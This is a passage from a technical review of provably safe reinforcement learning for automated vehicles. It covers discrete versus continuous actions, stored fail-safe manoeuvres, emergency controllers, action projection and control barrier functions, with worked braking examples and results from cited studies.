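The induction used to prove Proposition 1 shows that the ego vehicle cannot cause an unavoidable collision if it starts in a verified state and every assumption holds. Such a collision therefore indicates an earlier failure, such as a broken traffic rule, a wrong measurement or an unsafe starting state.

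### What the safety layer can recognise

The layer can first recheck the stored manoeuvre using the latest prediction. If all road users have kept to the assumed limits, the manoeuvre should still pass, because the earlier prediction already included everything they could do now. If it fails, the likely causes are a broken assumption, a road user missing from the earlier prediction or a sensor error. The layer can also look for violations directly. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that formalised traffic rules could help it detect when to activate a fail-safe planner.

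If the stored manoeuvre passes, the guarantee still holds, and the failures come from the set of discrete actions or from the prediction. The layer can check whether the set is too coarse by testing other values. In the braking example, one test of −8 m/s² would be enough.

Söntges and Althoff explain in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* that most planners look for an escape by testing a sample of possible motions. A denser sample will eventually find an escape if there is one, but no finite sample can prove that there is none. A set of discrete actions is a very sparse sample, so if they all fail the check, that is weak evidence that the car is trapped.

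Reachable sets can prove that a car has no escape. An over-approximated reachable set contains every state the car could reach, so a collision is unavoidable if no part of the set is collision-free. Söntges, Koschi and Althoff use this in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets* to calculate a time after which no evasive manoeuvre can exist. This time is an upper limit, so the last real chance to escape may come earlier. The car could start measures to soften the collision when this time is reached.

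Such a proof also depends on what the car has to avoid. If no plan avoids the whole set-based prediction, no plan is safe against everything others might do, but a crash may still not happen. To prove that a crash will happen, the layer would have to check plans against only the places that the other car is certain to occupy.

These places disappear quickly as the prediction extends further ahead. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, the prediction for 0.4 seconds ahead puts the car's centre somewhere on a 1.3-metre stretch. If we ignore sideways movement, a car 4.8 metres long is therefore certain to cover 3.5 metres of road. One second ahead, the stretch is 6.3 metres long, and the car is not certain to cover any point. An unavoidable collision with a moving car may therefore be provable only in the last second.

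The safety layer cannot detect during a drive that it is being too cautious, because that would require knowing what other drivers will do. Engineers can look for excessive caution in recordings afterwards, for example by counting how often the layer blocked a zone that no other driver entered. Some of those blocks may still have been correct, because another driver could lawfully have entered the zone.

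### Are continuous actions necessary?

The braking example seems to show that an agent needs continuous actions, since the safe values lay between or beyond the available discrete ones. Wang and Althoff add that discretisation can make an agent learn a worse policy than it otherwise could.

The argument is stronger when steering matters. A braking car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, but the distance it travels while moving aside grows only in proportion to speed. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues point out in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving* that a fast car can therefore start swerving later than it would have to start braking, if there is free space beside it. As a rough comparison, a car modelled as a point that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but only 14 metres to move 2 metres sideways.

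Braking and steering also share the tyres' limited grip. In the friction circle, a standard model of this limit, the two accelerations must satisfy

a_brake² + a_side² ≤ a_max²

At 11.3 m/s, the car in the rough comparison needs 8.0 metres to avoid an obstacle, whether it only brakes or only swerves. If it brakes at 4.8 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 6.4 m/s², which uses all of the available 8 m/s², it needs 7.4 metres. If the only discrete actions were pure braking and pure swerving, neither would avoid an obstacle 7.7 metres away.

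Designers could add that combination, but menus grow quickly when they include every combination. With n values for each of m controls over k time steps, there are nᵐᵏ possible plans. The agent in Wang and Althoff's study sets two controls for each of the 50 time steps in a 2-second plan. Even with three values per control, a menu of every such plan would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ entries. The Aachen menu avoids most of this growth because each entry covers only the next decision and a conventional planner fills in the movement.

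A car can have a safe option without continuous actions. In the braking example, adding −8 m/s² to the set of discrete actions is enough. More generally, the first 0.4 seconds of the stored manoeuvre can always be included as an action, and it will pass the check as long as the assumptions hold. The Aachen layer's fail-safe action already serves this purpose.

For braking alone, including the hardest braking value matters more than having many values. The range of actions that pass the check shrinks as the zone gets closer, and with 6.25 metres left only −8 m/s² passes. At that distance, a thousand values between −7.9 and 4 m/s² would all fail, but a set containing only 0 and −8 m/s² would still include a safe action. With steering, the most effective action may be any point on the friction circle, so no finite set can include them all.

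A discrete action set is also easier to check because the work grows only linearly with the number of actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey. Even so, in the 2020 lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues, generating and checking a trajectory for every action instead of only the chosen one made training at least 16 times slower.

For a continuous range of actions, the layer has to compute the safe values or search for one by optimisation. This can be fast for a limited task. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) presents a filter that makes the smallest changes needed to keep a car within the road's boundaries, up to 40 times a second. The filter does not handle other traffic.

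A continuous safety layer can also fail to find a safe action. Wang and Althoff discarded 464 of 2,816 recorded motorway scenarios (16.5%) because their method found no safe plan along the lane from the starting state. They acknowledge that a safe manoeuvre may exist even when the optimiser finds none. One reason is that the optimiser needs a safe set with a simpler shape, which kept about 92% of the original area on average. A layer that tests discrete actions individually does not need this simplification.

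Another drawback of continuous actions is that they often need longer training. In Wang and Althoff's study, the continuous agent without a safety layer crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of training.

A continuous range mainly gives the agent a better choice among safe actions. In the braking example, the agent could brake more gently by choosing −5.21 m/s² and still be travelling at 7.9 m/s after 0.4 seconds, whereas the stored manoeuvre would slow it to 6.8 m/s. If the other car then turns away, the ego vehicle has lost less speed, and the driver behind has had more time to react. But the milder choice uses up all the spare distance, so if the zone stays blocked, only full braking will pass the check at the next decision.

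Adding a single discrete action at −6 m/s² would leave the car at 7.6 m/s and provide most of the same benefit. A continuous range has a greater advantage when the agent has to coordinate several controls, because a discrete set then needs many more actions to come close to the best combination. Krasowski similarly uses discrete actions where high-level decisions matter most and continuous ones where the agent needs the full range of controls.

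### A three-action menu compared with a continuous range

Wang compared the two approaches on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The continuous agent sets the car's acceleration and turning rate directly. Its safety layer uses control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the car may approach the edge of its safe set. The discrete agent, from the 2020 lane-changing study, chooses between moving left, moving right and staying in lane, while a conventional planner controls the speed. Its safety layer uses set-based prediction to mask unsafe choices and falls back on a verified cruise control when every choice is masked.

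| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no safety layer | 83.4% | 3.1% |
| Continuous, with safety layer | 93.2% | 0% |
| Continuous, with safety layer and a penalty for corrections | 88.1% | 0% |
| Three actions, masked | 85.7% | 0% |

The best continuous agent reached its goal 7.5 percentage points more often than the masked agent, and neither agent collided. In their survey, Krasowski, Wang and colleagues caution that the gap could be due to the "coarse discretization of the action space in three actions". An action set that also included several accelerations, like the one used at Aachen, might have narrowed the gap.

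The two agents also had different safety layers and probably faced different tests. Wang appears to have taken the discrete agent's figures from the 2020 study instead of running it again, because both papers give it the same 23% collision rate with the safety layer switched off. In the 2020 study, the best masked agent reached the goal in 87.5% of tests, close to Wang's 85.7%. Scenarios lasted about 12.5 seconds in the 2020 study and 40 seconds in Wang's.

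The continuous agent's advantage also depended on the traffic. In a simulator where other cars react, the version that did best on the recordings reached its goal in only 68.8% of tests, compared with 88.0% for the agent without a safety layer. Adding the penalty for corrections raised the success rate with the safety layer to 82.4%. Wang gives no result for the masked agent in this simulator.

Three actions seem to have been enough for the task in the lane-changing study, since agents without a safety layer reached the goal in 95.0% and 97.1% of tests, depending on the type of neural network. With the layer, the rates fell to 87.5% and 75.4%, respectively. Krasowski and colleagues attribute their agents' caution in dense traffic to predicted regions that left little free space. But with only three actions, each rejection also removed a large share of the agent's options, so the comparison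 cannot separate the effect of having few actions from that of a cautious prediction.

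## Fail-safe manoeuvres when no action passes

A safety layer can keep its guarantee even when it rejects every available action, because it prepares a fallback one decision earlier. Before it accepts an action, it appends a fail-safe manoeuvre to it and verifies the two together as one plan. If every action then fails the next check, the car carries out the manoeuvre already verified, so it doesn't need to search for a new one.

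### Two planning cycles

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 8 m/s, 8.8 metres from a conflict zone that another car could reach in 1.4 seconds. The ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long and cannot clear the 3.5-metre zone by then, so it must be able to stop before the zone. As in the Aachen study, each action lasts 0.4 seconds, regular braking is at most 4 m/s², and the fail-safe manoeuvre brakes at 8 m/s².

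| Time | Speed | Distance to the zone | Result of the check | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.0 m/s | 8.8 m | Accelerating at 2 m/s² passes | Accelerates |
| 0.4 s | 8.8 m/s | 5.4 m | Every regular action fails | Starts the stored braking manoeuvre |
| 0.8 s | 5.6 m/s | 2.6 m | Every regular action fails | Continues braking |
| 1.2 s | 2.4 m/s | 1.0 m | Braking at 4 m/s² passes | Lets the agent choose again |

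In the first cycle, accelerating at 2 m/s² takes the car 3.4 metres forward and raises its speed to 8.8 m/s. Full braking from there takes another 4.8 metres, so the car would stop 0.6 metres before the zone. The layer accepts the action and stores the braking manoeuvre.

The second check begins at 0.36 seconds, just before the action ends. Even the hardest regular braking would now need 6.4 metres, and the car has only 5.4. The car therefore starts the stored manoeuvre at 0.4 seconds, from the position and speed for which the layer verified it. If a regular action had passed, the manoeuvre attached to it would have replaced the stored one.

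The stored manoeuvre needs no new proof as long as the assumptions hold, so it is available even if the second check takes too long to finish. The car does not have to complete the manoeuvre, because Krasowski and colleagues repeat the check while it is under way. Here the agent can choose an action again after 0.8 seconds of hard braking.

### Braking or clearing the junction

Full braking to a standstill is the simplest fail-safe manoeuvre, but proving it safe depends on the road surface. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of a very slippery road, a car can brake at only about 2.9 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 38 metres, compared with 14 metres at 8 m/s². A safety layer that assumes 8 m/s² on such a road would approve plans that the car cannot carry out.

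Where the car stops also matters. Because the Aachen layer considers only vehicles within 50 metres, it can accept a braking plan that leaves the car standing in a junction that is empty for the moment. Drivers who arrive later would have time to stop but could not get through.

This is one reason for the layer's other manoeuvre, accelerating out of the junction before braking. It suits a car that can no longer stop before the zone, but it requires enough free road on the far side for the car to stop behind any other car there.

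The accelerating manoeuvre depends on the engine as well as the tyres. Krasowski and colleagues let the ego vehicle accelerate at 8 m/s², which would take it from 0 to 50 km/h in 1.7 seconds, faster than most road cars can manage. Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s has 15 metres to go before it is clear of the zone, and holds its speed for 0.4 seconds before accelerating. It would be clear after 1.4 seconds if it accelerated at 8 m/s², but after 1.6 seconds at 3 m/s². If another car could arrive after 1.5 seconds, the layer would approve the plan based on the higher figure, and a car that could only reach the lower one might collide. A real car would need a lower figure, and the layer would then approve fewer plans for going first.

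Hard braking can also cause a collision from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, the rear car hits the front car at about 28 km/h.

Under legal safety, that collision is the following driver's fault, but drivers do follow too closely. In their 2020 lane-changing study, Krasowski and colleagues found that the human drivers in the motorway recordings violated the safe distance to the car ahead, even by a lenient formula that assumed a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s². A designer who wants to avoid all collisions, including those that are not the ego vehicle's fault, therefore has a reason to use full braking rarely.

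### Following the car ahead, or computing a manoeuvre

Stopping is a poor fallback on a motorway. The lane-changing study uses a provably safe adaptive cruise controller, developed by Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, which keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead. The controller can do this indefinitely, so the car never has to stop to be safe.

The layer still attaches full braking to the end of each candidate trajectory, but only as a test, and the car never follows the braking part. If the car could brake fully from the end of the trajectory without a collision, that end state is invariably safe, and the cruise controller can take over from there.

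This arrangement disturbs traffic less. Krasowski and colleagues report that their agents drove at almost the same average speeds as the human drivers they replaced. The cruise controller deals only with traffic in the ego vehicle's lane, so it could not be the only fallback at a junction, where the danger may come from the side. It also relies on other drivers leaving a safe distance when they merge in front.

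With the motorway layer, the car has to finish a lane change once it has begun, whereas the Aachen layer can abandon one that has become unsafe. The motorway layer checks the whole change in advance, since its trajectories can last up to 2.7 seconds and a change is assumed to take 2 seconds.

A planner can also compute a new fail-safe manoeuvre for each situation. Pek and Althoff do this in *Fail-safe motion planning for online verification of autonomous vehicles using convex optimization* (2021). In a convex optimisation problem, any locally best solution is also the best overall, so solvers are fast and reliable. Krasowski and colleagues describe their check as similar, except that it uses only the two fixed manoeuvres.

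An optimiser can generally combine braking with steering and choose a milder manoeuvre where there is room for one. However, it has to find a solution before the current plan runs out. If it finds none, the layer must reject the new action, but the older stored manoeuvre remains valid.

### Emergency manoeuvres after a broken assumption

All these manoeuvres are safe only under the layer's assumptions. If an assumption fails, the car may need an emergency manoeuvre, which aims to make a collision less likely or less severe but is not proven to do either.

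In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) train an agent to steer a container ship. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea normally require one vessel to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. If the other vessel does not take suitable action, the ego vessel must make a last-minute manoeuvre that minimises the risk. The rules do not define that risk or describe any state that is safe for ever, such as a car waiting behind a stopped car. Krasowski and Althoff therefore could not formally specify a safe emergency manoeuvre, and they say they cannot verify that theirs minimises the risk.

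The software predicts everywhere the other vessel could be over the next 180 seconds. If that region overlaps the path the ego vessel would take by keeping its course and speed, an emergency begins and the emergency controller takes over. This can happen even if the other vessel has broken no rule, because the prediction includes turns that its crew may never make.

The controller has three modes:

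- It normally steers for a point behind the other vessel's stern.
- If the vessels are approaching nearly head-on, steering for the stern would make the situation worse. The ego vessel turns 90 degrees instead.
- If the other vessel is approaching from almost directly behind and is still far enough away, the ego vessel accelerates. The controller uses this mode only when the set-based prediction shows that accelerating will resolve the emergency.

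The emergency controller may accelerate or slow the ego vessel at up to 0.24 m/s², five times the limit for the agent's regular actions. It returns control to the agent once the other vessel is behind the ego vessel, moving away and at a sufficient distance.

Krasowski and Althoff trained ten agents and tested them on about 600 constructed encounters and 49 from recorded traffic. The emergency controller was active in 6.2% of time steps in the constructed encounters and 3.0% in the recorded ones. No agent with the safety layer collided, while agents without it collided in about 3% of the constructed encounters and 0.4% of the recorded ones.

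The proof shows that the system follows the formalised rules, including the rule to switch to the emergency controller, but not that the controller will avoid a collision. The only evidence that it will comes from tests with one other vessel at a time. In the constructed encounters, that vessel kept an almost constant course and speed, which made it easier to avoid than a vessel that turns towards the ego vessel.

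### Learning to avoid an obstacle on a slippery road

An emergency manoeuvre for a car may need nearly all of the tyres' grip. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained an agent to steer around a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. A sharp turn may avoid the obstacle but make the car spin.

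The safety measure combines the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability. Using recordings of more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional test drivers, a neural network learned to estimate the worst value the measure would reach if the car responded as well as possible. The agent then learned to steer in simulation, with a penalty for entering states that the network rated as unsafe.

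In simulation, across ten random seeds, this agent always passed the obstacle and returned to its lane. An agent whose cost depended only on the current state did so in 70% of runs. A third agent, which used the new cost but a simpler method of adjusting the cost's weight during training, succeeded in 90%. None of the three hit the obstacle, so the improvement was in keeping control and recovering afterwards.

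Jiang and colleagues also tested the agent on a production car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. Both the agent and a conventional planner and controller cleared the obstacle. The agent's peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1 for the conventional system, and its peak steering angle was 4.96 degrees, compared with 11.25.

These results are promising for situations in which a stored braking plan would no longer work. But the real-car comparison covers only one type of scenario, with a single stationary obstacle. The method limits the expected total of a learned cost, so it offers no hard guarantee. It would fit best as an emergency planner that takes over from a verified layer once that layer's assumptions have failed.

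### Trying several fallbacks in order

A car does not have to go straight from its preferred action to hard braking. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, add a series of fallbacks to an arbitration graph, a hierarchy of driving behaviours from which the software selects the best one that applies. Each behaviour, such as following the lane or changing to the left, produces both an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. The software accepts the behaviour only if the fail-safe trajectory avoids every position that other vehicles could reach in the worst case. If the preferred behaviour fails, the software works through these options:

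1. It tries the next-best behaviour.
2. It continues the last planned trajectory, if that is still safe.
3. It carries out the fail-safe trajectory.
4. It makes an emergency stop.

If a planner fails for a single time step, for example because of a software fault, the car can continue smoothly along its last trajectory while the planner recovers.

Only the emergency stop skips verification. The software has to send the car some command even when every other option has failed, so Spieker and colleagues recommend a stop that is simple, predictable and independent of the traffic situation. That makes it less likely to malfunction, but it could still stop the car in front of crossing traffic.

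One simulated test used a lane-change behaviour that was deliberately too optimistic. Without verification, the car chose to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds with a faster car coming up in the next lane. With verification, it fell back on following its own lane, slowed down and waited until the other car had passed, without needing the fail-safe trajectory. The tests used handcrafted scenarios, so they show that the fallbacks work as intended but not how often a car would need each one.

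### Choosing the action that looks least risky

Some safety layers have no stored manoeuvre. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent a safety budget for each run. The layer divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, then tightens the result in dense or rapidly changing traffic to set the highest risk allowed for the next action. If the agent's choice exceeds that limit, the layer replaces it with the discrete action with the lowest predicted risk. The layer predicts risk from how close the car would come to other vehicles.

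Across four simulated driving tasks, the layer reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. At the intersection, the rate fell from 4.5% to 0.7%, the smallest relative reduction of the four. The method takes little computation and works with an existing agent without retraining. Its theorem guarantees that every action will stay within the risk limit, provided that an action within the limit always exists. The guarantee therefore does not apply when no action passes, which is when a fail-safe manoeuvre is needed.

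Distance can also be a misleading measure of risk. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s, with a stationary car 15 metres ahead and another car 5 metres behind, also at 12 m/s. A rule that maximised the predicted distance to the nearest vehicle after 0.4 seconds would choose to accelerate, since the nearest vehicle is the one behind. After accelerating at 4 m/s² for that time, the ego vehicle would need 11.6 metres to stop but have only 9.9. Braking at 4 m/s² instead would bring the car behind slightly closer but leave ample room to stop. A check that included a braking manoeuvre would reject the acceleration.

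### The cost of frequent use

A verified fail-safe manoeuvre preserves the safety guarantee no matter how often the car uses it, but frequent use makes for poor driving. In the example of two planning cycles, the car goes from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 8 m/s², and loses almost three-quarters of its speed within 0.8 seconds. If the zone then opens, it has to speed up again. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and each sudden stop risks a rear-end collision if the driver behind is following too closely. Designers can discourage frequent use by penalising the agent whenever it triggers the manoeuvre.

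Once a car has stopped, standing still is its fail-safe manoeuvre, and this remains valid for as long as it waits. The safety proof doesn't require the car to move again, so it can remain stuck indefinitely. This is mostly what happened at Neuköllner Strasse, the junction that Krasowski and colleagues excluded from their results.

Two cars with the same safety layer could block each other permanently. The layer bars the ego vehicle from a conflict zone while another car is waiting close to it, so if both cars are waiting there, neither may enter. Both remain safe, but the traffic behind them cannot move. A right-of-way rule would resolve this, but only if the layer applied it.

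### Choosing a fallback that makes progress

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) studies how to choose a safe replacement that also helps the agent reach its goal. The agent moves through grids of 36 or 49 cells. It learns a route in one grid and then has to handle changes such as new obstacles. The usual safety layer replaces any unsafe move with "stop".

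Their layer checks whether the agent's planned moves are verified safe over the next few steps, before the agent reaches the danger. If they are not, the layer simulates possible routes, replacing unsafe moves along the way. It uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of how good each move is. The agent then makes the best move according to that copy, and the process repeats at the next step.

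When new obstacles blocked the learned route, the agent that could only stop never reached its goal. An agent that predicted one step ahead found a way round, and its routes averaged 6% longer than the best possible. Predicting two steps ahead reduced the excess length to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

Stopping did better in a second grid, where a closed gate opened after three steps. The agent that waited at the gate took the shortest possible time, while the predictive layer with one-step prediction took about 6% longer. Waiting is a good fallback only when the obstacle will soon be gone, which a car at a junction often cannot predict.

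Jin and colleagues do not claim that their method finds the best route among moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. Their agent occasionally makes a random safe move to escape from loops. A random safe move would not help the two waiting cars, because every action that passes the check keeps them out of the zone.

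## Correcting an unsafe action in a continuous action space

When an agent chooses its actions from a continuous range, the safety layer doesn't have to discard an unsafe one. It can change the action just enough to make it safe. Krasowski and colleagues define this method, action projection, as an optimisation problem. If the agent proposes action a in state s, the car carries out

ã = arg min dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

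The action ã is the verified safe action closest to a. Here dist measures how much two actions differ, and φ is the safety function, which equals 1 for verified actions. If the agent's action passes the check, the distance is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged.

In the earlier braking example, the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s with 7.5 metres left before a blocked conflict zone, and any acceleration from −8 to about −5.21 m/s² passes the check. If the agent proposes −1 m/s², projection changes this to −5.21 m/s², while action replacement with the stored fail-safe manoeuvre gives −8 m/s². A proposal of −6 m/s² would go through unchanged.

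Projection moves an unsafe action to the boundary of the safe set, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes. In the braking example, the car therefore keeps no spare distance. Proposals of −1, 0 and 4 m/s² also all lead to the same braking, which can make it harder for the agent to learn from its mistakes.

The designer has to choose the distance function, and the choice affects how the car drives. Suppose an action becomes safe if the car either brakes 3 m/s² harder or steers 0.05 radians further to the left. A function that compares the raw numbers would select steering, because steering angles in radians are small numbers. Designers can correct for this by giving each control a weight. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a discrete set of actions may have no sensible distance. It isn't obvious whether "change to the left lane" is closer to "brake" or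 to "change to the right lane".

Finding the closest safe action is easiest if the safe set is convex, meaning that every action on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. The closest safe action is then unique, and standard solvers find it quickly. However, safe sets in traffic are often not convex. If a stationary car blocks the middle of a wide road, the ego vehicle may be safe if it swerves to either side at 4 m/s², but not if it takes the average of these two actions, which is to drive straight on. Many methods therefore search only a convex part of the safe set and ignore the rest.

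### Projecting a whole trajectory

Wang and Althoff published the most complete method of this kind for road traffic in 2023. They knew of no earlier one that gave a learning agent with continuous actions a hard guarantee for unlimited time. Every 0.4 seconds, their agent proposes a new 2-second trajectory, divided into steps of 0.04 seconds. To keep the movement smooth, the agent controls the second derivatives of the acceleration and of the path's curvature, rather than setting the acceleration and steering directly.

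If u_k stands for the inputs at step k, the safety layer solves

minimise Σ ‖u_k − u_k,agent‖²

with three kinds of constraint. The trajectory must respect the car's dynamics and physical limits, stay in a collision-free area at every step, and end in an invariably safe state. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which solvers can handle quickly. Most of the method consists of turning the traffic around the car into linear constraints.

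The layer begins with set-based prediction, using the same three abstractions as SPOT. It treats the edges of the road as stationary obstacles, so a trajectory that avoids every obstacle also stays on the road.

Next, it computes which final states are invariably safe. The car must end at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and, if it moves into a new gap, from the vehicle behind. The calculation allows for bends, because cornering uses some of the tyres' grip. If a car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then at 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 100 metres it has only 6.9 m/s² left for braking.

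The vehicle behind makes the set of safe final states non-convex. Suppose that vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and both it and the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle merges ahead of it at speed v, the gap must be at least 31 − v²/16 metres, which is 24.8 metres at 10 m/s and 6 metres at 20 m/s. The state halfway between these two safe states, 15 m/s with a gap of 15.4 metres, is unsafe because the required gap at that speed is 16.9 metres.

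Wang and Althoff replace the curved boundary with a straight line and shift it until no unsafe state remains on the permitted side. In this example, the shift is 1.6 metres, so the car loses up to that much usable road at some speeds. The step takes 2.2 milliseconds on average, compared with 186 for a general-purpose method, and keeps slightly more of the safe set than that method does.

### Driving corridors

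The layer also has to compute the ego vehicle's reachable set, which contains the states the vehicle can reach in the meantime. At each time step, it removes the states that would overlap another vehicle's predicted region. It then divides the remaining set into rectangles and records which rectangles the vehicle can reach from each one.

A driving corridor is a chain of these collision-free areas, one for each time step, that the car could pass through in order. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead in the right-hand lane. One corridor stays behind the lorry, and another moves into the left-hand lane and passes it. The two together would not form a convex area, because a position halfway between them could be inside the lorry. Within a single corridor, the car's position at each time step only has to stay between a minimum and a maximum.

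Wang and Althoff keep the corridors that lead to an invariably safe final state. They try these in order, starting with those closest to the lateral position where the agent's own trajectory would end. If the agent's trajectory was to overtake, the layer therefore searches for a safe way to overtake before it searches for a way to stay behind.

The reachable set comes from a simplified model that treats the car as a point, so it may include positions the real car cannot reach. This does no harm because the trajectory must also satisfy a more detailed model of the car when the layer solves the quadratic programs.

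For each corridor, the layer solves one quadratic program for movement along the road and then another for sideways movement. A single program for both would not be convex, because the effect of steering depends on speed. The first program fixes the speeds, so the steering limits are constants in the second. For example, a car at 20 m/s with a grip limit of 8 m/s² can follow a curve with a radius of 50 metres if it isn't braking. If the first program has it braking at 6 m/s², the tightest curve it can follow has a radius of about 76 metres.

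The first program sets the braking without accounting for how much steering the second will need, so the second may have no solution even when gentler braking would have left enough grip to steer.

If the layer finds no solution, the car continues along its previous trajectory, which leads to an invariably safe state. It switches to an emergency planner only if it reaches the end of that trajectory without a new one. The previous trajectory therefore serves the same purpose as the stored fail-safe manoeuvre in the Aachen study, but it is as close to the agent's plan as the constraints allowed.

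### Results on recorded motorways

Wang and Althoff tested the method on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. They first replaced the agent with random inputs to check whether the layer could handle any proposed action. The layer found no safe plan along the road in 16.48% of scenarios, which they later discarded, and no safe sideways movement in another 1.13%. The ego vehicle reached its goal in 23.8% of scenarios and ran out of time in 47.1%. In the remaining 11.5%, another vehicle caused a collision, but the ego vehicle never caused one or left the road.

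They then trained an agent with the layer switched on, and it never caused a collision or left the road during training.

The 11.5% of collisions that others caused is high for normal traffic, probably in part because a car driving at random behaves strangely and the recorded vehicles around it could not react.

The guarantee also depends on strong brakes. In the published parameters, every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, can brake at up to 11.5 m/s². If two cars at 30 m/s can both brake that hard and the one behind needs 0.3 seconds to react, a gap of 9 metres is enough. If the car behind can brake at only 8 m/s², the gap must be 26 metres. On a real car, the layer would have to use that car's own braking limit, and it would then reject more of the agent's plans.

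The software was not fast enough for a real car. The table gives the average time that each part of the layer took.

| Part of the safety layer | Average time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the other vehicles | 185 ms |
| Computing the driving corridors | 111 ms |
| Solving the two quadratic programs | 112 ms |
| Computing the invariably safe states | 43 ms |
| Whole layer, including other steps | 473 ms |

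The agent replans every 400 milliseconds, so on average the answer would arrive 73 milliseconds late. Wang and Althoff describe the software as a prototype and expect it to run faster without its Python interfaces. The projection takes less than a quarter of the time, so most of the possible savings are elsewhere. A late answer isn't necessarily dangerous, because the car can keep following its last verified trajectory, but the car would respond to the agent more slowly.

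All these tests took place on roads with two or three lanes in each direction and no crossing traffic. Wang and Althoff say that reachability analysis works in arbitrary traffic situations, and the general approach is not limited to motorways. But their safe final states are gaps between vehicles travelling in the same direction. At a junction, the layer would also need to decide whether the car may stop in or near a conflict zone. The motorway results are little evidence of how often it would find a corridor there.

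### Control barrier functions

Many researchers use a simpler way of projecting actions that looks only at the next moment. A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The safety layer allows only controls that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ. When h is large, the car may approach the edge of the safe set quickly. The permitted rate falls as h falls, and at the edge itself h may not decrease any further. A car that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays in it.

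For the braking example, let h be the spare distance, which is the distance D to the zone minus the distance the car needs to stop:

h = D − v²/16

If the car accelerates at a, the spare distance shrinks at a rate of v(1 + a/8). At full braking, −8 m/s², it doesn't shrink at all. The condition becomes

v(1 + a/8) ≤ γh

and the table shows the highest acceleration it allows at 10 m/s.

| γ | With 11.5 m left (h = 5.25 m) | With 7.5 m left (h = 1.25 m) |
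|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | −3.8 m/s² | −7 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 0.4 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| 4 per second | 8.8 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

A small γ makes the car brake early and gradually. With γ at 1 per second, the car must already brake at 3.8 m/s² with 11.5 metres left, although it could safely hold its speed for another 0.4 seconds. A large γ interferes less but delays braking.

With the last value in the table, the car might not stop in time. If it braked at 4 m/s² for 0.4 seconds and then braked fully, it would need 8.09 metres to stop, but it has only 7.5. The condition applies to a single instant, so a layer with this γ would have to recalculate the limit much more often than every 0.4 seconds.

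A discrete-time version avoids this by requiring h to keep at least a fixed share of its value from one step to the next. If the car must keep half its spare distance over 0.4 seconds, it has to brake at 6.6 m/s² or harder. If h only has to stay at or above zero, the car has to brake at 5.21 m/s² or harder, the same as for exact projection.

### When no control satisfies the barrier condition

This example works because h includes the stopping distance. If h were simply the distance to the zone, its rate of change would depend only on the current speed, not on the acceleration the layer has to choose. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that distance has a relative degree of 2 with respect to acceleration, meaning that acceleration first appears in its second derivative. High-order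 control barrier functions handle this by applying the condition twice.

Suppose the designer requires the car's speed in m/s to be at most 1.5 times its distance to the zone in metres. At 7.5 metres the limit is 11.25 m/s, so a car at 10 m/s has a margin of 1.25 m/s. If the designer applies the barrier condition to this margin, with γ set to 2 per second, the car has to brake at 12.5 m/s² or more. If its brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², the layer has no solution, even though the car could stop with 1.25 metres to spare.

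Xu and colleagues tested a filter of this general type in 2025 with a poorly trained agent in four traffic scenarios. The agent hit the road's edges an average of 7 to 29 times per run without the filter and never with it. However, road edges don't move, so they are much easier to handle than other drivers.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that barrier functions can guarantee safety for unlimited time when the surroundings are static. They list several difficulties in other settings: a suitable function is hard to find when obstacles move, many functions exclude a large number of safe states, and measurement errors and limits on the controls are hard to include. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee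 (2026) add that no general method produces a valid barrier function for a system with limited controls. Researchers often use a function that only looks suitable, and lose the guarantee whenever the optimiser finds no solution.

### Why longer horizons made one barrier method less safe

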